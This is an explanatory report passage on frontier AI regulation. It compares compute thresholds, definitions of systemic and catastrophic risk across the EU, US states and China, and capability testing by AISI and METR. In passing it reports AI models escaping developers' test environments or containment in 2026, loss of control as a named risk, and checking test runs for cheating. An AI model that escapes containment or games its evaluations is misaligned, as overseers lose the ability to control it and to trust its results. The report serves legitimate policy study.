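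Most companies that adapt someone else's model don't take on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on those duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning (extra training on a smaller set of examples) takes. The threshold exempts thousands of small firms, but also anyone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, which takes very little computation.

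### The American lines

The 10²⁶ threshold in American law comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required developers to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government for any model above that threshold. It set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House called its requirements unnecessarily burdensome and said they would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership. This objection was to government oversight in general and had little to do with where the thresholds were set.

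California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected to using a model's size and cost to decide whether rules apply. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed safety plans and a way to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

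A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold but imposes different duties. It mostly requires companies to publish and report information, so a crude threshold does less harm when it covers a model it shouldn't.

SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, must publish a report when it releases one, tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (broadly, mass casualties or very large losses from one incident) and send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. From 2027 a state department will recommend each year whether to update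 these definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments that replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. From 1 January 2027, these companies must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day and also covers large frontier developers, who will need an independent audit every year from 2028. The three states' laws cover similar companies, but their requirements differ more.

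### Where compute and danger part ways

Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation, so models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable over time. Epoch AI found suggestive evidence of this when it estimated several models' training compute from their benchmark scores alone and compared the estimates with the true figures. Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model, took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but it scored like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored like a model with more than four times its compute. The method is rough, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, and some estimates were too low. If efficiency tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026.

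Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent", widens the gap because the student picks up much of the parent's skill with little computation. The Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate private training text but not the computation used to train the parent. For example, with invented figures, a developer might have a trillion-parameter parent that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens of text with the parent takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a 50-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, takes another 3 × 10²⁴. The total that counts is 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU's threshold, although training the parent took thirty times the threshold.

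A decent reason to leave out the parent model is that including it would put every small model distilled from a frontier model over the threshold, however limited the smaller model is. As a compromise, the 2025 New York bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million.

The EU counts computation that improves a model before release, including the reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason, but not the computation it uses to produce each answer. Reasoning models work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and they usually do better on hard problems when they work for longer. A customer who pays for a thousand times more computation per answer gets a more capable system, but the legal figure stays the same. Because of this, Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores.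 In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) already named efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as threats to the EU's threshold.

### The protein model that the EU rules miss

Specialist models expose a different weakness, the one Newsom had in mind. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works on proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design proteins that do not exist in nature, which helps with vaccines and medicines. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that it could also help someone make a biological weapon. They divide such an attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 might make four of them easier. They did not test this by experiment, and they acknowledge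 that other specialists doubt today's biological tools add much danger.

The Act applies its systemic-risk duties only to general-purpose models, and the Commission's guidelines tie that status to generating language, or images and video from text. ESM3's danger is uncertain, but because it generates proteins, it appears to fall outside the rules regardless. The guidelines also list models of "physical systems" among their examples of what is out of scope. Yet Annex XIII, which guides the Commission when it designates models, lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs to consider, which suggests that the drafters had models like ESM3 in mind.

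Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission either read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3, or revise its guidelines, which it can do alone. The most robust but slowest fix would be for Parliament and the member states to amend the Act so that a model can count as a systemic risk without being general-purpose.

The paper's figure of about 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download, looks wrong. Multiplying 6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion tokens gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹, and the developer would have had to run through its data some 165 times to reach 10²⁴. The figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's filtered service. If so, the open version is also well under 10²³, even though the restricted one is above it, and dropping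 the language requirement would not by itself bring the open version under the rules.

The revoked American order would have caught the large version through its biological line:

| Rule | Line | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) | Largest ESM3 (about 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | 10²³, and generates language, or images or video from text | Covered | Not covered |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵, for general-purpose models | Covered | Not covered |
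| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Not covered | Covered |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ and over $100 million | Not covered | Not covered |

### Revenue, users and tested ability

Revenue is the easiest alternative to check, because accountants already audit it. It also spares young companies that could not afford a compliance department. But AI laboratories spend money long before they earn it. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, California would impose only the lighter duties on it. The same goes for a developer that gives its models away. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover a rich laboratory with no customers.

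The number of users, or "reach", is a useful measure for harms that grow with use. A chatbot that handles distressed teenagers badly does far more harm if fifty million of them use it than if a thousand do. EU law already places extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to 10,000 registered business users there, and the Commission can take this into account when deciding whether to designate the model. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study from the Commission's in-house research centre that proposes reach as a key indicator and explains how to measure it.

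The number of users a model has is a poor guide to misuse, though, since one user is enough for an attack. The models that escaped from their developers' test environments in 2026 had no customers. Counting users is also hard when people use a model inside other companies' products, and nearly impossible once they can download it.

Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring what governments care about. The EU's legal definition is based on capability, and the US federal framework involves a classified benchmark. But the tests that matter come after most of the training, when the developer has already taken some of the risk, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. A law based only on capability would also leave developers unsure whether it covered a model until that model was finished.

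Another oddity of the European definition is that it compares each model with "the most advanced models", so the threshold rises whenever somebody releases a better one. A model that can help with a cyberattack on a hospital is no less dangerous to the hospital after a rival releases a stronger model. A relative test picks out the leading developers, who will meet new dangers first, but it stops covering older abilities just as they become cheap and widespread. A fixed test would keep covering them, and it would apply to more companies every year. The Commission says explicitly that it does not read the definition as a fixed level.

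### The pressure to raise the EU's line

Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with an estimated 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and could not rule out another 22. Its list stops around the middle of 2025, so the number in December 2026 is certainly higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold would keep the number down only for a short time. In May 2025 Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to keep raising a compute threshold or cope with a large number of models.

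Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany want the threshold raised to reduce the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international safety survey, also supported a revision. Epoch AI's estimates help explain France's interest, since they put two models from the Paris company Mistral at 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵. Both would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶, along with Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4. Among the models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would remain above it.

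Raising the threshold would let the Commission's staff concentrate on the most advanced models, which the Act's definition targets. But because of efficiency gains, a new model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is much more capable than the models legislators had in mind in 2023, and a higher threshold would free it from the presumption of systemic risk. Developers of weaker models can already contest their classification, so the current threshold is less rigid than it looks. Contesting it takes time and legal staff, however, and a company like Mistral has less of both than Google.

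The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu, but the Commission judges when that is. It can make the change through a delegated act, a legal instrument that changes details without reopening the law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note made a review of the compute threshold one of that year's priorities and ranked work on the criteria for systemic risk lower. That order is risky because, if the threshold rises, the Commission will depend more on designating individual models, and it needs the criteria to do that.

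In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross it within months. The EU amended the Act the following month. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, presents those amendments mainly as a response to missing standards and late national preparations, which led the EU to postpone the deadlines for high-risk systems.

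The scientific panel that can alert the European Commission to dangerous models has existed only since June 2026. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* covers the panel's meeting of 23 November, including its plans and its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of containment. It mentions no new threshold or designated model, though a short news item could omit a designation. At the time of the meeting, the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects.

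The Commission's AI Office has begun enforcement, sending its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Some of them concerned safety and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), objects that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. A developer that estimates its own compute at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the notification threshold and has nothing to notify. With the 30% margin the Commission allows, the true figure could be 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, and nobody outside the company will check the estimate unless the AI Office asks for the records.

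## Naming the harms that count

Once a government has chosen which developers to regulate, it has to decide which harms they must look for. Developers have little legal reason to test for a harm that the law leaves out. The EU and American definitions overlap on weapons and on AI that escapes human control, but differ on almost everything else.

### The EU's definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU's single market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

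Which harms count depends mostly on when a risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This is unclear, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) discusses three readings. On the strictest, a kind of harm counts only if older models cannot cause it at all. Hardly anything would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. On the loosest, a harm counts if the most advanced models have the ability behind it, even if weaker models share that ability. Writing text would then be a high-impact capability, and almost any harm would qualify.

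Hacker and colleagues would prefer the loosest reading but think a middle one fits the Act best. Under the middle reading, an existing harm can count if its combined probability and severity are markedly greater with the most advanced models. As an invented example, suppose fraudsters cheat 100,000 people a year using an older model and would cheat 105,000 using a frontier model. Suppose also that a poisoner has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a thousand people with an older model's help and a 1 in 100,000 chance with a frontier model's. The poisoning risk would count because the frontier model makes it a hundred times greater. The fraud risk rises by only 5%, so it probably wouldn't count, even though fraud is certain to hurt far more people.

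The phrase about the market may be there because the EU passed the Act under its power to harmonise the single market. If the phrase refers only to commerce, it is a strange test for racial discrimination or a lie about an election candidate. Hacker and colleagues prefer to read "market" as a legal order that includes fundamental rights, and they would eventually delete the phrase.

The value chain is the line of companies that build on a model, so the phrase fits a flaw that spreads from the model into their products. It fits biological weapons less well, since one person could get help making them directly from the model through a chat window. The EU still treats biological weapons as a systemic risk, so its officials evidently don't apply the phrase strictly.

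None of these harms appears in Article 51, the main test for which models the Act's strictest rules cover. That test is based on capabilities, and the harm is described separately in Article 3(65). Hacker and colleagues point out that Article 51, read alone, would classify any model among the most advanced, even one with near-perfect safeguards. They argue that a model must also pose a risk that meets Article 3(65). The Commission, however, refuses to accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption. The Act's definition also ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, although people have used image generators well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures of real women.

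### Four named risks, and a procedure for the rest

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns the definition into tasks. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, where a model makes them much easier to cause or much more damaging.
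- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, where persuasion, deception or personalised targeting distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people making high-stakes decisions.

To identify any other risks, the developer starts from the five kinds of harm in Article 3(65) and lists the risks of each kind that its model might pose. The Code gives examples, including discrimination, privacy, concentration of power and animal welfare. The developer must also consider past incidents, near misses and information from the Commission's AI Office.

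The developer then checks each risk against the conditions in Article 3(65) and against six features that make a risk more worrying, such as how fast the harm would arrive and how hard it would be to undo. It also examines where the risk might come from, using the Code's list of possible sources, which includes biased behaviour and a large number of users. If the developer decides the risk is systemic, it writes scenarios for how the harm could happen and analyses them as it would for the four named risks. If it decides its new model is no more biased than older ones, it can stop considering discrimination as a risk at this point.

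The company that would pay for the extra work therefore decides whether it is necessary. It has to report its process to the AI Office, so officials can at least look for conclusions that suit the company. For the four named risks, the Code requires developers to define measurable levels of capability that show how serious the danger has become, but for other risks it allows looser criteria if such levels aren't suitable.

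### Two meanings of "systemic"

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. Hacker and colleagues quote a standard definition of it as the chance of a breakdown in a whole system, rather than "breakdowns in individual parts or components". In the bank runs of the 1930s, for example, local failures spread through the financial system. The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic" in a fairly similar sense, for the effects of very many people and firms using AI at once, such as changes in employment.

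Under that usage, a terrorist getting a model's help with a nerve agent counts as malicious use. The EU classes the same case as a systemic risk and lists it first. Job losses are a leading example of systemic risk in the international survey but are not among the EU's four named risks. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act has made systemic risk a flexible legal category without settling what it means.

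Hacker and colleagues want to bring the EU's definition of systemic risk closer to the one used in finance. They would ask how large the damage is, whether it harms society beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether it can cascade. These criteria would cover dangers that no single model causes. For example, banks whose trading models learned from similar data might all sell at once in a crisis. In another case, the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, and the images spread on X, the social network Grok is built into. An assessment of one model's capabilities could easily miss either problem.

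### Catastrophic risk in three American states

The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law that Governor Newsom signed, uses numbers. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. All of that harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

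- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 was a drafting choice. An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed in committee, required more than 100 victims.

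The condition about human oversight seems to exclude an attack on a hospital network if criminals direct the model step by step, however many patients die, though the same attack counts if the model carries it out on its own. Under the EU's Code, cyber offence includes help that makes such attacks much easier for people, so a developer there has to consider both cases.

California also excludes harm from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, so a developer cannot excuse its model on the grounds that a rival's gives the same answer. In the EU it might be able to, because on the middle reading of "specific to", a danger that weaker models pose equally isn't a systemic risk.

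The other two states copied California's definition. The New York State Senate's (2026) January bill to amend the RAISE Act repeats it almost word for word, including the exclusions. Governor Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same threshold and three kinds of conduct. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions "virtually identical" and says the laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers are unlikely to build separate models for each state.

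### China's longer list

China's AI Safety Governance Framework sorts risks by how they arise. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 2.0 in September 2025. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the first version had two groups: risks inherent in the technology and risks from applying it. Version 2.0 added "derivative" risks, which are wider effects on society and the environment.

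Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* traces all three groups to the framework's first version and gives examples of each. Biased training data is an inherent risk, while deepfake scams and help with nuclear or biochemical weapons are application risks. Derivative risks include job losses, data centres' electricity use, the loss of students' creativity through reliance on AI, and AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. Version 3.0 keeps the three groups and adds a set of risks for AI agents, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

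The Chinese list is much broader than the Western ones, partly because adding a risk to it has fewer consequences for companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes version 2.0 as non-binding guidance, so no company faces a fine under it for failing to study, for example, effects on students' creativity. China has moved closer to Western concerns about extreme risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that a Chinese standards roadmap shows growing worry about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

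### Four cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular harms. Suppose a frontier model gives someone expert help with a chemical weapon that kills 80 people. Every list includes this harm, though California would not count it if the person could have found much the same instructions in, say, a textbook.

Suppose a gang uses a model to cheat 400,000 people out of $3,000 each. The $1.2 billion total is above California's threshold, but the gang is supervising the model and the losses come from hundreds of thousands of separate thefts. If an AI agent ran the whole fraud unsupervised, it would count as "theft by false pretense", which is on California's list, and the case would depend on whether one campaign is one incident. SB 53's list of definitions doesn't include "incident". In the EU, a mass fraud might qualify as harmful manipulation because it deceives a large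 population, but only if frontier models make it markedly worse.

False answers are harder to classify. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) collect real cases in *Beyond Accuracy*. ChatGPT told a Norwegian user that he had murdered his children, and it accused an American law professor of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper report that didn't exist. Hacker and colleagues would treat isolated cases like these as individual harms. They think false answers become systemic when there are enough of them to damage trust in shared sources of information, including evidence in court.

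Even then, the EU's definition fits false answers poorly, because better models usually make fewer mistakes. In one 2024 study that Hacker and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 invented material 40% of the time and GPT-4 29%. A developer could conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced models. But a more capable model may make its remaining errors more convincing, so that people are more likely to act on them, though somebody would have to measure this. California doesn't count false answers. If a chatbot gave 60 people the same wrong dose of a drug and all of them died, California's definition would not cover the deaths, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes or escaped anyone's control.

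Gradual job losses meet the EU's conditions better. They directly affect the market, and more capable models can replace more kinds of work. The Code's examples include "economic security", so a developer could add job losses to its own list. But when an insurer stops hiring junior staff, nobody can say how much of that is due to one developer's model and how much to competitors' models or a weak economy. The American states do not count a lost job as an injury or as property damage.

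| Case | EU AI Act and Code | California, New York and Illinois | China's framework (non-binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapon that kills 80 people | Yes, a named risk | Yes, if the help was expert-level and not otherwise public | Yes, application risk |
| 400,000 small frauds run by a gang | Perhaps, as harmful manipulation | No | Yes, application risk |
| Widespread false answers | Doubtful | No | Probably, where the content misleads people |
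| Gradual loss of jobs | Possibly, if the developer lists it | No | Yes, derivative risk |

### What a single-incident threshold leaves out

There are good reasons for California's choice of a single incident. An incident has a date, a place and a count of victims, so developers can work backwards from it to what their model would have to do to cause it, and courts can tell afterwards whether it happened.

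The definition leaves out harms that accumulate across separate incidents. Thirty poisonings with three victims each would injure 90 people, and none would count. In December 2025, attorneys general wrote to AI companies citing at least six chatbot-related deaths. Even 600 such deaths would not count, because each would be a separate incident and none would involve a weapon, a listed crime or an escape.

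It also leaves out harms with no clear cause. Under the American laws, a model doesn't have to be the only cause, but it must have contributed materially to an event. Insecure code that spreads through thousands of small websites causes no such event until an attacker exploits it, and by then it may be impossible to find out which model wrote the code.

Legislators could instead add up the harm from each model over a year, but anything popular would then cross the threshold. Criminals use the telephone network for a great deal of fraud, yet few people would call it a catastrophic risk. A model with hundreds of millions of users could cause less harm per user than its rivals and still cause the most in total. The EU's phrase "at scale" allows small harms to add up, but it specifies no number, so a developer cannot tell when it has reached the threshold.

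Both systems use a much lower bar for reporting harm that has already happened. The EU counts a single death, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights, as a serious incident. A developer could therefore have to report discrimination that it had earlier decided not to study. California treats any loss of control that injures a person as a critical safety incident but has no equivalent for discrimination.

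### The dispute over the list

The EU's list could easily have looked different. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reported a survey of 76 experts on 27 safety measures, using four categories of systemic risk from the AI Act: disruption to critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias and discrimination. In the final Code, published in July 2025, only the weapons category remained a separate named risk. Disruption to critical sectors became part of cyber offence, damage to democratic processes became part of manipulation, and discrimination moved to the examples that developers may or may not take further. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension over this during the drafting.

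People who want a short list argue that some disasters leave no chance to learn from mistakes. A court can compensate a job applicant whom a biased model rejected, but it can't compensate thousands of people who have died in an epidemic. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, said it was meant to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Very few companies can build models that pose such dangers, and no other body of law is aimed at those dangers. Discrimination is already illegal whichever software an employer uses. Developers would also find it harder to budget for a longer list, since they can't easily estimate the cost of protecting every fundamental right. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that California's law concentrates on catastrophe rather than on "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or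 privacy concerns".

The other side answers that the more immediate harms are the ones backed by evidence. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the first draft of the Code from a company that hosts open models, warned that work on extreme risks would leave better-documented ones short of resources. It also warned that developers would handle the latter badly by looking only at the model and ignoring the context. But the second warning weakens the case for a longer list. If discrimination depends mostly on how an employer uses a model, adding it to the developer's duties won't do much to reduce it.

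Hacker and colleagues argue more convincingly that some discrimination does belong to the model. When hundreds of companies screen applicants or borrowers with the same model, they share its biases, and the same people may be turned away everywhere. No single company can see that pattern. The evidence on whether advanced models are worse is mixed. Post-training has reduced some explicit bias, but one study found that subtler associations grew stronger with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues rely partly on the point that more people use and trust advanced models. That is a fair reason to worry, but it concerns popularity, while Article 3(65) ties the risk to capabilities.

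Requiring the same evidence for everyday harms and extreme risks also favours the everyday harms, because fraud and discrimination are recorded every day, while a catastrophe leaves no record until it has happened. This is a good reason to keep extreme risks on the list without proof, but not to leave everyday harms off it.

The more important question is whether another law covers the harms that a short list omits. Existing law covers employers who discriminate, but people harmed in conversations with a chatbot have much less protection, because no licence or product approval applies and lawsuits come only after the harm. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, elections and children. But it applies to an LLM only when the model is part of one of those platforms or of an equally large search engine.

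Hacker and colleagues propose that the EU define systemic risk without mentioning the most advanced models, and then state separately which developers must address it. A government could still exempt small companies to spare them the cost, without implying that their models are harmless. California's legislature came close to this when it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law.

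Legislators can also write separate duties for separate harms. As introduced, HB 4705, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would require both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. A large provider whose chatbot teenagers use would have to publish a plan even if the danger to them could not be called catastrophic.

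## Testing what a model can do

If a law names cyberattacks or chemical weapons among the harms it covers, someone has to test whether a particular model could help with them. Capability evaluations do this by measuring what a model can do under set conditions. They don't measure how much harm the model will cause, which also depends on who uses it and what defences they meet.

### How a test works

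Hacking is a good example because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and publishes its methods. Testers cannot let a model attack a real hospital, so they build tasks that stand in for real attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve hidden text, called the "flag". AISI grades these challenges from beginner to expert level.

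Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

The tester then connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and feeds back their results until the model finishes or reaches a set limit. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the network. A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers run each task several times. They report the share of attempts that succeed or, for a long task, the average number of steps completed.

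Testers need human scores to judge whether a model's score is impressive. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, pays skilled engineers and security specialists to attempt its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. Even when the tasks are ready, METR needs at least a week or two to test one model, partly because tasks break and staff have to check suspicious runs for cheating. Measuring how much a model helps a person takes a different experiment, called an uplift study.

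### Who tests, and what they get to see

The UK has no frontier AI statute that requires developers to hand over their models, so AISI relies on their cooperation. Anthropic gave it early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that AISI had an advantage because it had run the same tests on earlier models and could compare the results directly.

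The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency and works with developers through voluntary agreements. But the June 2026 executive order put national security officials in charge of a separate, classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government can then ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access before the first outside release. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that outsiders cannot catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the work. Secrecy does have the clear advantage of keeping the benchmark's questions out of training data.

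METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. The big AI companies give METR free computing credits but no money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. In 2026 Anthropic let METR spend 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* lists internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff among the things METR saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, but an official who reads the assessment still has to take its main judgement on trust.

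### Time horizons

METR is best known for a measure that puts very different tasks on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the steps. Staff first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, usually from the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (If one person takes an hour and another four, that gives two hours.) They run the model six times on each task and then fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is

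$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person $t$ hours, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is $h$, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With invented values of $h = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about four hours, and the model usually finishes several times faster. Its even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it succeeded every time on roughly a third and failed every time on another third.

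In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Capability is also getting harder to measure, partly because testers are running out of hard tasks. Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails, and by spring 2026 METR had few left. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May METR warned that anything above 16 hours on its older tasks was unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive because someone has to pay an engineer for days to measure how long they take a person.

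Tasks that a computer can mark also cover only part of what researchers do. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measuring such work means paying experts to read it, and the experts disagree with one another.

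The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for this and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, because a consistent error in the human times, as large as the spread between individuals, would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 10-hour horizon could then be about 4 hours or 23. A government can rely on METR's trend, but a rule that applied above, say, 24 hours would depend on a much less certain number.

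AI agents do worse on real work than the tests suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, a time horizon of very roughly three hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do. Some of the gap may arise because METR times contractors who are new to each problem and probably take longer than people who know the project. The gap may also be smaller for hacking than for research, since an attacker either gets into a system or doesn't.

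### Leaked answers and broken questions

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of programming. It consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, and it succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests.

By early 2026 the best score had risen to 80.9%, and OpenAI looked into why progress had slowed. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of its models had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct repairs failed. If all 82 were impossible, a model could score at most about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that.

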